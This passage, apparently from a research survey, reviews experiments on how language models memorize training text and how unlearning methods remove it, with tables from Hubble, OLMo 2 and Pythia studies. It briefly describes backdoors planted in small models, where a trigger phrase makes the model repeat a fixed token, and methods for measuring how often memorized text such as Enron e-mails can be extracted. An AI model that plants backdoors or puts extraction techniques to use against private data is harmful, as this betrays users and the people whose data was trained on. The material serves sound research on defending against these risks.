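Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned every model on all the facts before unlearning, with five passes over the questions and answers. Llama then knew nearly all the facts, but it had learned many of the popular ones in pretraining and most of the rare ones only in fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't separate a fact's popularity from the stage at which the model learned it. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk and colleagues found that pretrained and fine-tuned models respond differently to unlearning.

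The table gives ROUGE-L scores after attempts to remove 10% of the facts. A good method would lower the forget score and leave the retain score near its starting value.

| Model and method | Rare facts: forget | Rare facts: retain | Popular facts: forget | Popular facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
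| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B, before unlearning | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The Gemma results fit the conclusion that popular facts are harder to remove. All four methods lowered the score on rare facts by roughly 30% or more, but three of them hardly changed the score on popular facts. The fourth, RMU, lowered the popular score more than the others did, but it damaged the retained facts even more.

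The Llama results fit this pattern less neatly. Gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular facts than of the rare ones, but doing so also damaged more retained facts. For each point lost on the retain score, gradient ascent lowered the forget score by 2.8 points when it targeted rare facts and by 1.4 when it targeted popular ones. For NPO, the figures were nearly equal, at 3.9 and 3.7. These ratios depend on when training stops, so they are only a rough guide to how selective a method is.

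Borisiuk and colleagues also write that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings, but their test of learning rates on Llama suggests the opposite for gradient ascent. At the lowest rate, with 15% of the facts in the forget set, gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts from 1.00 to 0.50 and the score on rare facts only from 0.97 to 0.94. At twice that rate, it destroyed nearly all the knowledge that the benchmark tests, whether the facts to be forgotten were popular or rare. The study used a single random seed, so some of its smaller differences may be due to chance.

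Borisiuk and colleagues report that the effect of popularity grows with model size, but the smaller models provide little basis for comparison. After fine-tuning, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama scored only 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare facts. An unlearning method cannot remove much from a model that has learned so little, and they acknowledge that this limits what those results can show.

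Their utility scores disagree with each other, as Krishnan and colleagues also found in OLMo. When gradient ascent removed popular facts from the largest Llama model, the score on retained facts fell from 0.99 to 0.41, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%. Anyone who relied on MMLU alone would have missed the loss of more than half the knowledge the method was supposed to preserve.

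## Experiments that plant text at known repetition counts

The OLMo experiments could not fully separate the effect of a fact's frequency from the effects of its fame or its connections to other facts. Wei and colleagues describe the same difficulty with word-for-word memorization, where a model may reproduce a sentence because it is simple or because the model trained on it many times.

Planting text solves this problem if researchers randomly assign how often each text appears. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 short biographies, some easier to learn than others, and randomly picks 500 to plant once and plants the rest 64 times. Each group will contain about the same share of easy biographies. If the model is then far more accurate on the second group, the extra copies must be the reason. Random assignment also roughly balances popularity, length and any unmeasured properties.

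Krishnan and colleagues controlled exposure counts only in small models trained on invented biographies. Hubble's models are much larger and were trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

### Planting the texts in Hubble

Wei and colleagues looked for accidental copies of any planted text longer than 40 tokens by searching the corpus for overlapping pieces of it, each half the text's length and starting a quarter of its length after the last. For a 200-token passage, they searched for the first, middle and last 100 tokens. They removed web documents that matched. This search misses paraphrases and, for a passage of that length, any quotation shorter than 100 tokens. Planted test questions are often so short that deleting every match could have removed too many web pages, so the researchers discarded the matching questions instead.

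The planted passages are 1,000-character extracts from Project Gutenberg books and recent Wikipedia articles. Most of the biographies describe invented people and follow a fixed template, and the rest come from records of the European Court of Human Rights. The test items come from benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The planted text also includes paraphrased sentences and chat logs.

To insert a copy, a program picked a training sequence of 2,048 tokens, placed the text between two web documents, and trimmed the sequence to its original length without cutting the planted text. The program inserted about 818,000 copies, but they make up only 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger one. The standard and perturbed models in each pair therefore trained on almost the same data in almost the same order.

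Most texts were planted rarely or not at all. For every text planted 256 times, there are about 2 planted 64 times, 5 planted 16 times, 10 planted 4 times, 10 planted once and 28 not planted at all. Planting so few texts 256 times is reasonable because a model's results on heavily repeated texts vary little.

Random assignment fails if texts in different groups overlap. This happened with ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with omitted words. Many ELLie items share a first sentence, and random assignment put some of these in different groups. The perturbed models answered more than half of the unplanted ELLie items correctly, while the standard models answered almost none. The true exposure count of those items was not zero, so Wei and colleagues concluded that ELLie could not be used to study repetition. They also trained three smaller models, planting only the copyright,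 privacy or test material in each. Each model behaved like the full perturbed model on its own material, so the different kinds of text seem to have had little effect on one another.

### Corpus size, timing and model size

Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, on nearly all their tests. They conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. With 256 copies, a text appears about once every 2 billion tokens in the larger corpus and about once every 400 million in the smaller one.

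Exposure counts from different models are therefore hard to compare. A text that occurs 256 times in Olmo 3's 6-trillion-token pretraining mix is twelve times as diluted as one planted 256 times in the larger Hubble corpus. A count that makes unlearning difficult in one model may have little effect in another.

To test timing, Wei and colleagues trained six models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, confining the planted texts to one half or one quarter of training. In the four runs that planted texts in a single quarter, memorization rose until the last copy appeared and then declined, so texts planted only in the first quarter left no measurable trace in the finished model. Texts planted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread over the whole run. These results suggest that spacing matters because the model has more time to forget between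 copies in the larger corpus.

Larger models memorized texts after fewer copies. The table shows how well a membership test separated planted texts from unplanted ones in models trained on 500 billion tokens. The test uses only the probability the model assigns to each text, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
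|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger standard model trained on none of the texts, but it still scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same test because the random groups were not perfectly balanced. The scores for texts planted once fall in that range, so they are not evidence of memorization.

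A book's popularity affected memorization much less than repetition did. Wei and colleagues planted passages from Gutenberg books with more than 5,000 downloads and from books with fewer than 100. The smaller models memorized both equally well, and the larger ones memorized passages from the popular books only slightly better. This result applies to exact wording. Popularity may matter more for facts about a book's plot or author, which other web pages also mention.

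The test format also affects how much memorization is detected. After only 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could fill in a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt included the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. No Hubble model could produce a person's long random identifier from the name alone, even when it could complete the identifier at the end of the biography.

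### Removing half of the most repeated texts

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the largest perturbed model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training. They used the passages from unpopular books and the template biographies. For each type, they defined three groups:

- **Unlearn:** half of the texts planted 256 times, which served as the forget set.
- **Keep:** the other half of the texts planted 256 times, which the model should still know afterwards.
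- **Unseen:** texts that they had not planted.

The main experiment used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set, and a second version used the Keep group. The metric for the passages was the average log-probability per token. For the biographies, it was how often the model picked the right detail from a list of candidates, given all the text before it.

They compared three methods. RMU changed three of the model's layers. Representation Rerouting (RR), which also works on internal activations, trained a small set of added weights. SatImp changed all the weights and gave some tokens more influence on the forget loss than others. They tried each method at many settings, with up to 54 combinations for RMU and 8 for RR.

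No method removed the Unlearn group while preserving the other two, though SatImp came closest. As the model lost the Unlearn texts, its scores on the Keep and Unseen groups also moved towards those of the standard twin. Using the Keep group as the retain set didn't solve the problem, and RMU and RR did worse with it. Wei and colleagues present these results as plots without a table of scores, so the differences are hard to quantify.

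These results suggest that the methods erased what the model knew about the type of text, not only the chosen examples. This explanation fits the biographies, which share a template. The perturbed model learned the template from the biographies in its training data, so it gives even unseen biographies a higher probability than the standard twin does. A method that damages this knowledge lowers the scores of every biography.

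The same effect makes the target for the Unlearn group too strict. Wei and colleagues aimed for the standard twin's score, but a model retrained with only the Unlearn group removed would still have learned the template from the remaining biographies. Its score on the removed biographies should be close to the perturbed model's score on the Unseen group. A method that reached the standard twin's score would have removed too much. The damage to the Keep group is still a failure, because a retrained model would have learned those biographies.

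Every text in the forget set had the same count, so differences in exposure could not make one text harder to remove than another. But this means the experiment can't show whether removal becomes harder at higher counts, as Krishnan and colleagues found for facts in OLMo. To test that, a researcher could repeat the unlearning with texts planted 16 and 64 times, split each group in half as before, and compare how much of the forget half disappears for an equal loss on the other half. The table suggests that 16 copies of a biography leave the larger model with something to remove, though one copy probably doesn't.

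### Different wordings and facts that share a paragraph

Krishnan and colleagues varied repetition and wording together. Hubble includes two models that help separate these factors. Wei and colleagues trained the two models, one of each size, on 100 billion tokens, replacing each copy of the template biographies and MMLU questions with a separate paraphrase by GPT-4.1-mini. A biography that appeared 64 times in one wording in the ordinary perturbed model's training data appeared in 64 wordings in the data for these models.

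When the prompt included the rest of the biography, the larger model trained on paraphrases picked the missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the paraphrase model did better at high repetition counts, probably because it had linked the facts to the person more than to a particular string of words. Paraphrasing showed no such benefit for the MMLU questions, where both models answered the original questions at chance level after training on paraphrases of them.

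Wei and colleagues did not run their unlearning experiment on the paraphrase models. Doing so with the repetition count held fixed would show whether varied wording makes a pretrained fact harder to remove.

Wu and colleagues tested two further conditions in their fine-tuned models, which help explain why removal became more selective when they paraphrased every fact. When only the forget facts had three wordings, the model lost fewer of them for a given loss of other knowledge than when every fact had one wording. When only the retain facts had three, removal became more selective. With both paraphrased, the protection of the retain facts apparently outweighed the added difficulty of removing the forget facts.

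However, the model trained on three wordings was also trained on three texts, while the comparison model was trained on one. Wu and colleagues treat this experiment as a test of frequency as well as wording. Separating the two would require training the comparison model on the same sentence three times.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether sentence structure matters when several facts share a paragraph. In one version, a sentence could combine several facts, such as a man's birth year, home state and job. In the other, each fact had its own sentence, such as "Parker Ross is the wife of Richard Perry." Removing individual facts was more selective when each had its own sentence. They suspect that the model learns facts together when their wording is intertwined. A verifier should therefore record how often a fact appears and whether it shares sentences with facts that the model should keep.

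Wu and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a model on a large enough controlled corpus. Hubble's template biographies would allow a similar test on pretrained knowledge. Each detail has its own sentence, so a researcher could try to remove a person's e-mail address from the model while keeping their occupation.

### Swapping documents into OLMo 2's training

The Hubble team trained every model from the start. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made a controlled comparison more cheaply by repeating only one stage of an existing model's training. They used the version of OLMo 2 with a billion parameters, which Ai2 pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 50 billion more. Their experiment had four steps:

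1. Collect documents and pair them so that both members of a pair have the same kind of source, similar length and similar predictability for the model before mid-training.
2. Flip a coin for each of the 7,814 pairs to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.
3. Repeat the mid-training from Ai2's checkpoint with the same data in the same order, but replace 0.2% of the chunks with the chosen documents.
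4. Compare the new model with the one Ai2 released, which serves as the control.

The comparison depends on the model not having already trained on the documents. Banaei and colleagues chose most of them from sources that should be new to the model, such as arXiv papers and Wikipedia pages written after its data were collected. They also searched all 13 components of the pretraining and mid-training data (8.3 tebibytes) for word-for-word overlaps of at least 40 words. They removed 156 documents that overlapped and filled their places in the pairs with other documents.

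The search could still have missed shorter quotations and heavy paraphrases. It can establish that a document is new to the model, but not that every fact in it is new. For example, a recent Wikipedia page about Henrik Aldersund would pass even if an older page had mentioned in one sentence that he grew up in Bergen.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, also needed unlearning targets that were absent from their models' pretraining data. They chose OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B because the public corpora allow this to be checked. One target is 5,000 instructions that begin with "Howdy!" and have science-fiction answers, mixed with 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The other is 2,000 questions and answers about a virtual world, mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones. If a target is absent from pretraining, its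 exposure count comes entirely from the added data.

The verifier still has to choose the right search string and the right corpus. "Howdy!" must occur on many web pages, so the verifier should search for it together with the planted answers. Liu and colleagues describe OLMo-2-7B as trained on Dolma, but Banaei and colleagues note that only parts of OLMo 2's training data come from Dolma. A target absent from Dolma could therefore still appear elsewhere in the data.

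### The trace of a single exposure

For each document, Banaei and colleagues calculated

gain = average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the control.

They then subtracted the held-out partner's gain from the inserted document's gain. Across 4,832 pairs of new documents inserted once, the average difference was 0.022, so one exposure made each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

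Subtracting the partner's gain is essential because documents that neither model trained on also became more probable. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042, more than the 0.023 attributable to inserting a particular paper. ArXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens, so the new model probably became better at predicting such papers in general, although some of the shift could come from technical differences between the two runs. A similar shift could mislead a test of unlearning, so if a forgotten paper becomes less probable, the verifier needs to check whether similar papers outside the forget set became less probable by as much.

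The trace of one exposure was also too weak to identify most individual documents. When Banaei and colleagues set a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. But 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a set of documents 80% of the time. Testing whether an unlearning method has removed the trace of one document seen once would be similarly unreliable, but testing a whole set might work.

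The trace grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. For arXiv papers, the average effect rose from 0.023 for one copy to 0.080 for four, 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected 41% of papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough because only about 100 pairs were available at each count.

The effect also faded during training. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps had a peak effect of 0.084 but kept at most 21% of it. Those inserted after step 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82%. Both groups therefore ended near 0.018, so someone who looked only at the finished model would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten nothing. The learning rate fell steadily to zero, so later documents changed the model less, but less training followed to overwrite their effect.

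In Hubble, by contrast, texts from the last quarter of training left a much stronger trace in the final model than texts from the first quarter. One possible reason is that Hubble's learning rate fell only to a tenth of its maximum, so the model could still learn easily near the end. Hubble also planted many copies of the texts it tracked, while most of the OLMo 2 documents appeared once.

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through Ai2's full post-training recipe to see whether it would erase the trace. They first excluded from the analysis any pair containing a document that overlapped the post-training data. The table shows the results for documents inserted once. The last column gives the score for separating inserted documents from held-out ones, where 0.5 is chance.

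| Stage completed | Average effect | Share of original effect | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

Most of the average effect survived, but not always in the same documents. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after the whole recipe was only 0.32. The separation score for StackExchange posts, which had been the easiest to identify, fell from 0.96 to 0.75. A developer therefore can't rely on post-training to remove the influence of a set of documents, even if some of them become harder to detect. Banaei and colleagues measured probabilities in one small model and did not test whether it could answer questions about the documents, so a surviving effect does not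 prove that the finished assistant could state a fact from any of them.

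## Removing passages the model memorized word for word

In the OLMo 2 experiment, a single exposure made each token of a document only about 2% more probable, far too little for the model to recite it. A model can continue other passages word for word, typically licences, Bible verses and legal rules, because many web pages copy them. Word-for-word recall is easier to test than knowledge of a fact, because a tester can compare the output with the original token by token.

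### Two tests for a memorized passage

Both tests split a training passage into a prefix, which the tester gives to the model, and the suffix that follows. In the exact test, the model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The passage is extractable if the output matches the whole suffix. Researchers often use 32 or 50 tokens for each part.

Most products instead choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different continuations. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability of the whole suffix s₁ … sₖ:

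p(suffix | prefix) = p(s₁ | prefix) · p(s₂ | prefix, s₁) · … · p(sₖ | prefix, s₁ … sₖ₋₁)

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes running the model once on the prefix and the true suffix together, which gives the probability of every token. The tester doesn't have to generate any text.

A passage can fail the exact test and still be easy to extract. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.99. At the remaining position, it gives the correct token 0.40 and a wrong token 0.55. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, so the passage fails. But the probability of the whole suffix is 0.99⁴⁹ · 0.40 ≈ 0.24, so a user who samples at random would get it about once in four attempts. Conversely, if all 50 tokens have a probability of 0.9, the passage passes the exact test, but random sampling would produce it only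 0.5% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues found a real case in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, then went wrong because the correct token ranked second. Every later token of the suffix would have ranked first. When the model sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the whole suffix had a probability of 16.2%. The number of attempts n needed for a chance q of seeing a suffix with probability p at least once is

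n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p),

so 14 attempts would give a 90% chance of extracting this one. Hayes and colleagues don't recommend a fixed threshold, because a developer might tolerate a risk for stock phrases that would be unacceptable for private data.

Of 10,000 examples from the Enron e-mails, which are part of the Pile, 1.3% were extractable from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model by greedy decoding and 9.04% by random sampling with unlimited attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. For phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile, the gap between the two methods widened as the number of copies grew.

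With enough attempts, a model could produce some texts by luck. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on e-mails that the smaller model had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts, only 0.3% of these e-mails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron examples. Most of the extra extractions therefore reflect memorization.

An unlearning method can pass the exact test by making one token of a passage the model's second most likely prediction instead of its first. A verifier who also calculates the suffix's probability before and after unlearning would see that the probability had barely changed.

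### Confirming the source and counting the copies

Neither test shows that a passage came from the training data. The simplest way to establish this is to draw candidate passages from the corpus itself, test which ones the model can continue word for word, and then count how often each appears there.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how often memorized passages occur in the Pile. They sampled a million sequences of 128 tokens, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce at least 32 tokens from about 9,000 of them. For 2,500 of these, they counted how often a 16-token piece of the reproduced text appeared in about a tenth of the Pile. 94% of the memorized sequences occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole corpus.

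They read the remaining 6% and concluded that the model had probably not memorized any of these sequences from a single exposure. More than half followed a template, such as program code in which the prompt already supplied the variable names. Others were variants of common texts, with different spacing or punctuation, that the search had missed. Still others followed a predictable pattern, such as a number series. Checkpoints saved before the model trained on a sequence could already produce it or a close variant. A verifier should therefore run the same test on an earlier checkpoint before trying to unlearn a passage that appears only once.

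Deleting every exact copy of a passage does not always prevent recitation. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed all verbatim occurrences of 1,000 memorized sequences from the training data of a version of OLMo-2-1B, but the resulting model could still recite a significant share of them. Licences were especially common among the memorized documents, so near-copies probably remained in the data.

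After confirming the passages, researchers can sort them by how many times each appears in the training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) call a memorized sequence "recollected" if it occurs up to five times in the Pile and "recited" if it occurs more often. For each group, they also selected sequences with similar counts that the model had not memorized. They left out program code and self-repeating text because a model can often complete these without having memorized them.

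They took memorized sequences from an existing list for Pythia, but could not reproduce 10 to 20% of them with the exact test. They attribute this to small numerical differences between computers, which can change the top-ranked token when two tokens have nearly equal scores. A verifier should therefore run the tests before and after unlearning on the same hardware and software.

### The first removal experiments

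In 2024, three groups tested ways to remove memorized text from models trained on the Pile. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, showed that an average can hide failures. They chose 32 Pile sequences of 200 tokens that the GPT-Neo models were known to reproduce word for word, and scored each sequence by the share of tokens the model predicted correctly given the true preceding text. On unseen text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averages about 33%.

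They applied gradient ascent until the forget set's average fell to that level, which earlier work had treated as success. But five of the 32 sequences still scored above 60%, and eight scored below 10%. The low scores are also a problem because they suggest over-unlearning.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou therefore count the sequences outside a normal range, which they set at 15% to 60%. Their selective gradient ascent recalculates every score after each pass and applies the next pass only to sequences above a chosen limit. If no sequence exceeds the limit but the average is still too high, it continues with the highest-scoring sequences.

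They describe sequences scoring above 60% as still extractable, but the score doesn't establish this. A model that predicts 60% of the tokens correctly would soon diverge from the original text when generating freely. Still, 60% is nearly twice the normal score for unseen text, so the model had clearly retained some trace of those sequences.

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 methods, most of them on small models they had built for the purpose. They trained these models on number sequences or Wikipedia text into which they had inserted altered sequences. Some alterations were random errors, and others were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase makes the model repeat a fixed token.

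Three of the methods were regularizers, which change the original training to discourage memorization. On Wikipedia text with random errors, the untreated model reproduced 13% of the altered sequences. With two of the regularizers, the model reproduced 13% and 17%. The third reduced the figure to zero, but the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

Fine-tuning on unaltered text also removed all the errors, and it lowered perplexity on test text from 57 to 52 (lower is better). But it took about an hour, and Sakarvadia and colleagues judged it too slow because their own method, BalancedSubnet, took a minute and a half and left perplexity at 57. BalancedSubnet was also the only one of the 11 unlearning methods that removed the backdoors from the Wikipedia model. The other ten each left at least 93% of them working.

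BalancedSubnet trains a mask that selects which of the model's weights to set to zero. Zeroing them should make the memorized sequences improbable while leaving other text as probable as before. An earlier version, Subnet, trains the mask only to make the memorized sequences improbable.

Sakarvadia and colleagues then applied eight of the unlearning methods to two Pythia models. The table shows the share of test sequences each model could reproduce word for word, and its perplexity on other text.

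| Method | Recited, 2.8B model | Perplexity, 2.8B model | Recited, 6.9B model | Perplexity, 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Slimming (removes neurons) | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Greedy (removes weights) | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

The starting figures are high because earlier researchers had chosen these sequences because they were memorized. BalancedSubnet removed most of the recitation, and perplexity rose by 5% in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one. Greedy removed more but reduced quality much more. The comparison with regularizers and fine-tuning covers only the small models, so it doesn't show how well those methods would work on Pythia.

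A later result weakens the conclusion that regularizers fail. *Apertus* (2025) reports on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose training loss left out some tokens according to a fixed rule. The models recalled planted Gutenberg passages no better than unseen text, even the passages repeated most often. But developers have to choose this loss before training, so it can't remove a passage from a finished model.

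### Altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model that no longer continues a passage from its original prefix would continue it from a different one. They used the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, and passages with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. To remove the passages, they tried gradient ascent, a version of it that changes only 0.1% of the weights, and a method that deletes 0.1% of the neurons.

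For each passage, the researchers wrote about a thousand altered prompts. Some began or ended at a different point in the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of suffix tokens the unlearned models reproduced, taking the best result from each set.

| Method | Original prompt | Different position | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
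| Gradient ascent on 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Deleting neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For the two gradient-based methods, the share of suffixes that the models reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Deleting neurons worked better against the altered prompts, but the model often responded to them with repetitive text, so part of the method's apparent success came from damage to the model.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the best of a thousand attempts will usually beat a single attempt, and some of the altered prompts included up to 20 tokens of the suffix. Running the same prompts on a model that had never seen the passages would show how much this extra help matters. Even so, a user who owns a copy of the text could try the same prompts, so a verifier can't rely on the original prefix alone.

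### Editing OLMo by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, developed a way to reduce recitation without training on a forget set. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorized text depends on precise weights, so its loss is sharply curved in some directions. These directions differ from text to text, so their curvature largely averages out over many texts. Directions that matter for many texts stay highly curved in the average. The method therefore removes the directions with low average curvature.

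The edit works on one matrix of weights at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and record the activations entering the matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Use these records to split the matrix into components and estimate the average curvature of each.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total.
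4. Set the rest to zero.

If four components have curvatures of 50, 30, 15 and 5 and the chosen share is 60%, the edit keeps the first two and deletes the others. Merullo and colleagues used a 60% share in layers 23 to 25 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which has 32 layers.

To find memorized passages, the researchers sampled Dolma documents and kept those in which the model predicted all 48 suffix tokens correctly after a 64-token prefix. Removing near-duplicates left 1,000 passages for this model. Although the curvature edit itself needs no memorized examples, the researchers used half of the passages to choose which layers to edit and to train BalancedSubnet. They tested both methods on the other half.

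In a second test, the model had to produce the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. The table also includes a simpler edit that deletes the weakest components of a matrix without measuring curvature.

| Model and method | Dolma passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
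| Simpler edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, original | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| Curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| Simpler edit | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

Merullo and colleagues count the loss of the quotations in their method's favour, because the method suppressed memorized text they had not targeted. That helps a developer who wants to reduce all recitation. But a developer asked to remove one publisher's articles needs to preserve the quotations, and BalancedSubnet did much better at that. Their own appendix describes the quotations as a check on whether the methods preserve knowledge outside the target.

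The simpler edit performed about as well as curvature in the larger model, so those results also give little reason to prefer curvature. Curvature has a clearer advantage in the smaller model.

The curvature edit damaged some other abilities. The larger model kept 95 to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions whose source text was in the prompt. It kept only 74 to 86% on factual questions without source text and 66 to 74% on tests that rely on arithmetic. In one example, the edited model reasoned through a problem exactly as before but calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

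Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% on questions about companies' chief executives but barely changed on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Krishnan and colleagues also found that OLMo loses rarer facts more easily, although here the loss was unintended.

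Changing the position of the prompt raised the average length of recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### Tracing memorization through Pythia's training

Eichin and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to study how memorization develops. For six models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they calculated how a training step changes the loss on a memorized sequence. They separated the effects of the sequence itself, the other training data and weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights during training. They simulated the steps at saved checkpoints because the records needed to reconstruct the original steps are not public.

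Their measure of alignment is 1 if a training step moves the weights in exactly the direction that makes a sequence more probable, 0 if it has no effect on the sequence, and −1 if it moves them the opposite way. In the billion-parameter model, a training step on the sequence itself had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones, and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones.

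The other training data worked against the recited sequences for most of training, but had almost no effect on the recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited sequences need many copies because other data keeps erasing them, while recollected ones need few because other data barely affects them. If so, further ordinary training might erase recited passages sooner than recollected ones, but Eichin and colleagues did not test this on finished models.

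They then used the same calculations to find the weights that had contributed most to memorization, and set those weights to zero. Deleting at most about 20,000 weights stopped the billion-parameter model from reciting any of the memorized sequences in the sample. The smaller deletions changed the average loss on the comparison sequences by less than 0.1, or at most a 10% rise in perplexity. Disabling a single attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, also stopped the recitation in models of up to a billion parameters.

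This is weaker evidence of removal than it may seem. Eichin and colleagues chose which weights to delete using the same 64 memorized sequences they tested afterward, and they used the exact test. Small numerical differences had already made some sequences fail that test, so deleting a weight might have moved one token from most probable to second most probable and left the rest of the passage almost as probable as before. They present the deletions mainly as a check on their analysis and acknowledge that the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

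### Separate weights or general language ability

Researchers disagree about whether a model uses particular weights to recite memorized text or reconstructs it with the weights it uses for all language. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the weights contain no discrete copy of the text in either case. If the information needed to recite a passage sits mostly in a few weights, a developer could delete those weights and leave the rest of the model intact. If reciting the passage depends on general language ability, removing it will damage the model.

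Several experiments support the view that memorized passages are stored in separate weights. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes earlier work which found that an attention head in the first layers of the smallest GPT-Neo model focuses on rare tokens and is crucial to memorization. BalancedSubnet and Eichin and colleagues both stopped most or all recitation by removing a small part of a model.

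*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It reports that a model became less able to recite its training data, and more capable overall, after training on text it had generated without any topic or question in the prompt. The method uses no forget set, so it can't target specific passages for removal. The result suggests that recitation and ability can change separately, but it isn't evidence that they depend on different weights.

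The best evidence that memorization is not separate from general language ability comes from planted text. Huang and colleagues took passages published after the Pile's cut-off date and checked that none shared more than 50 characters in a row with the Pile. They then continued training two versions of Pythia from the same checkpoint, one with the passages and one without. When training started from later checkpoints, which were better at language in general, the models memorized longer stretches after the same number of copies. The models also usually memorized natural passages better than the same tokens in shuffled order. Neither difference would be expected if memorization were a separate process.

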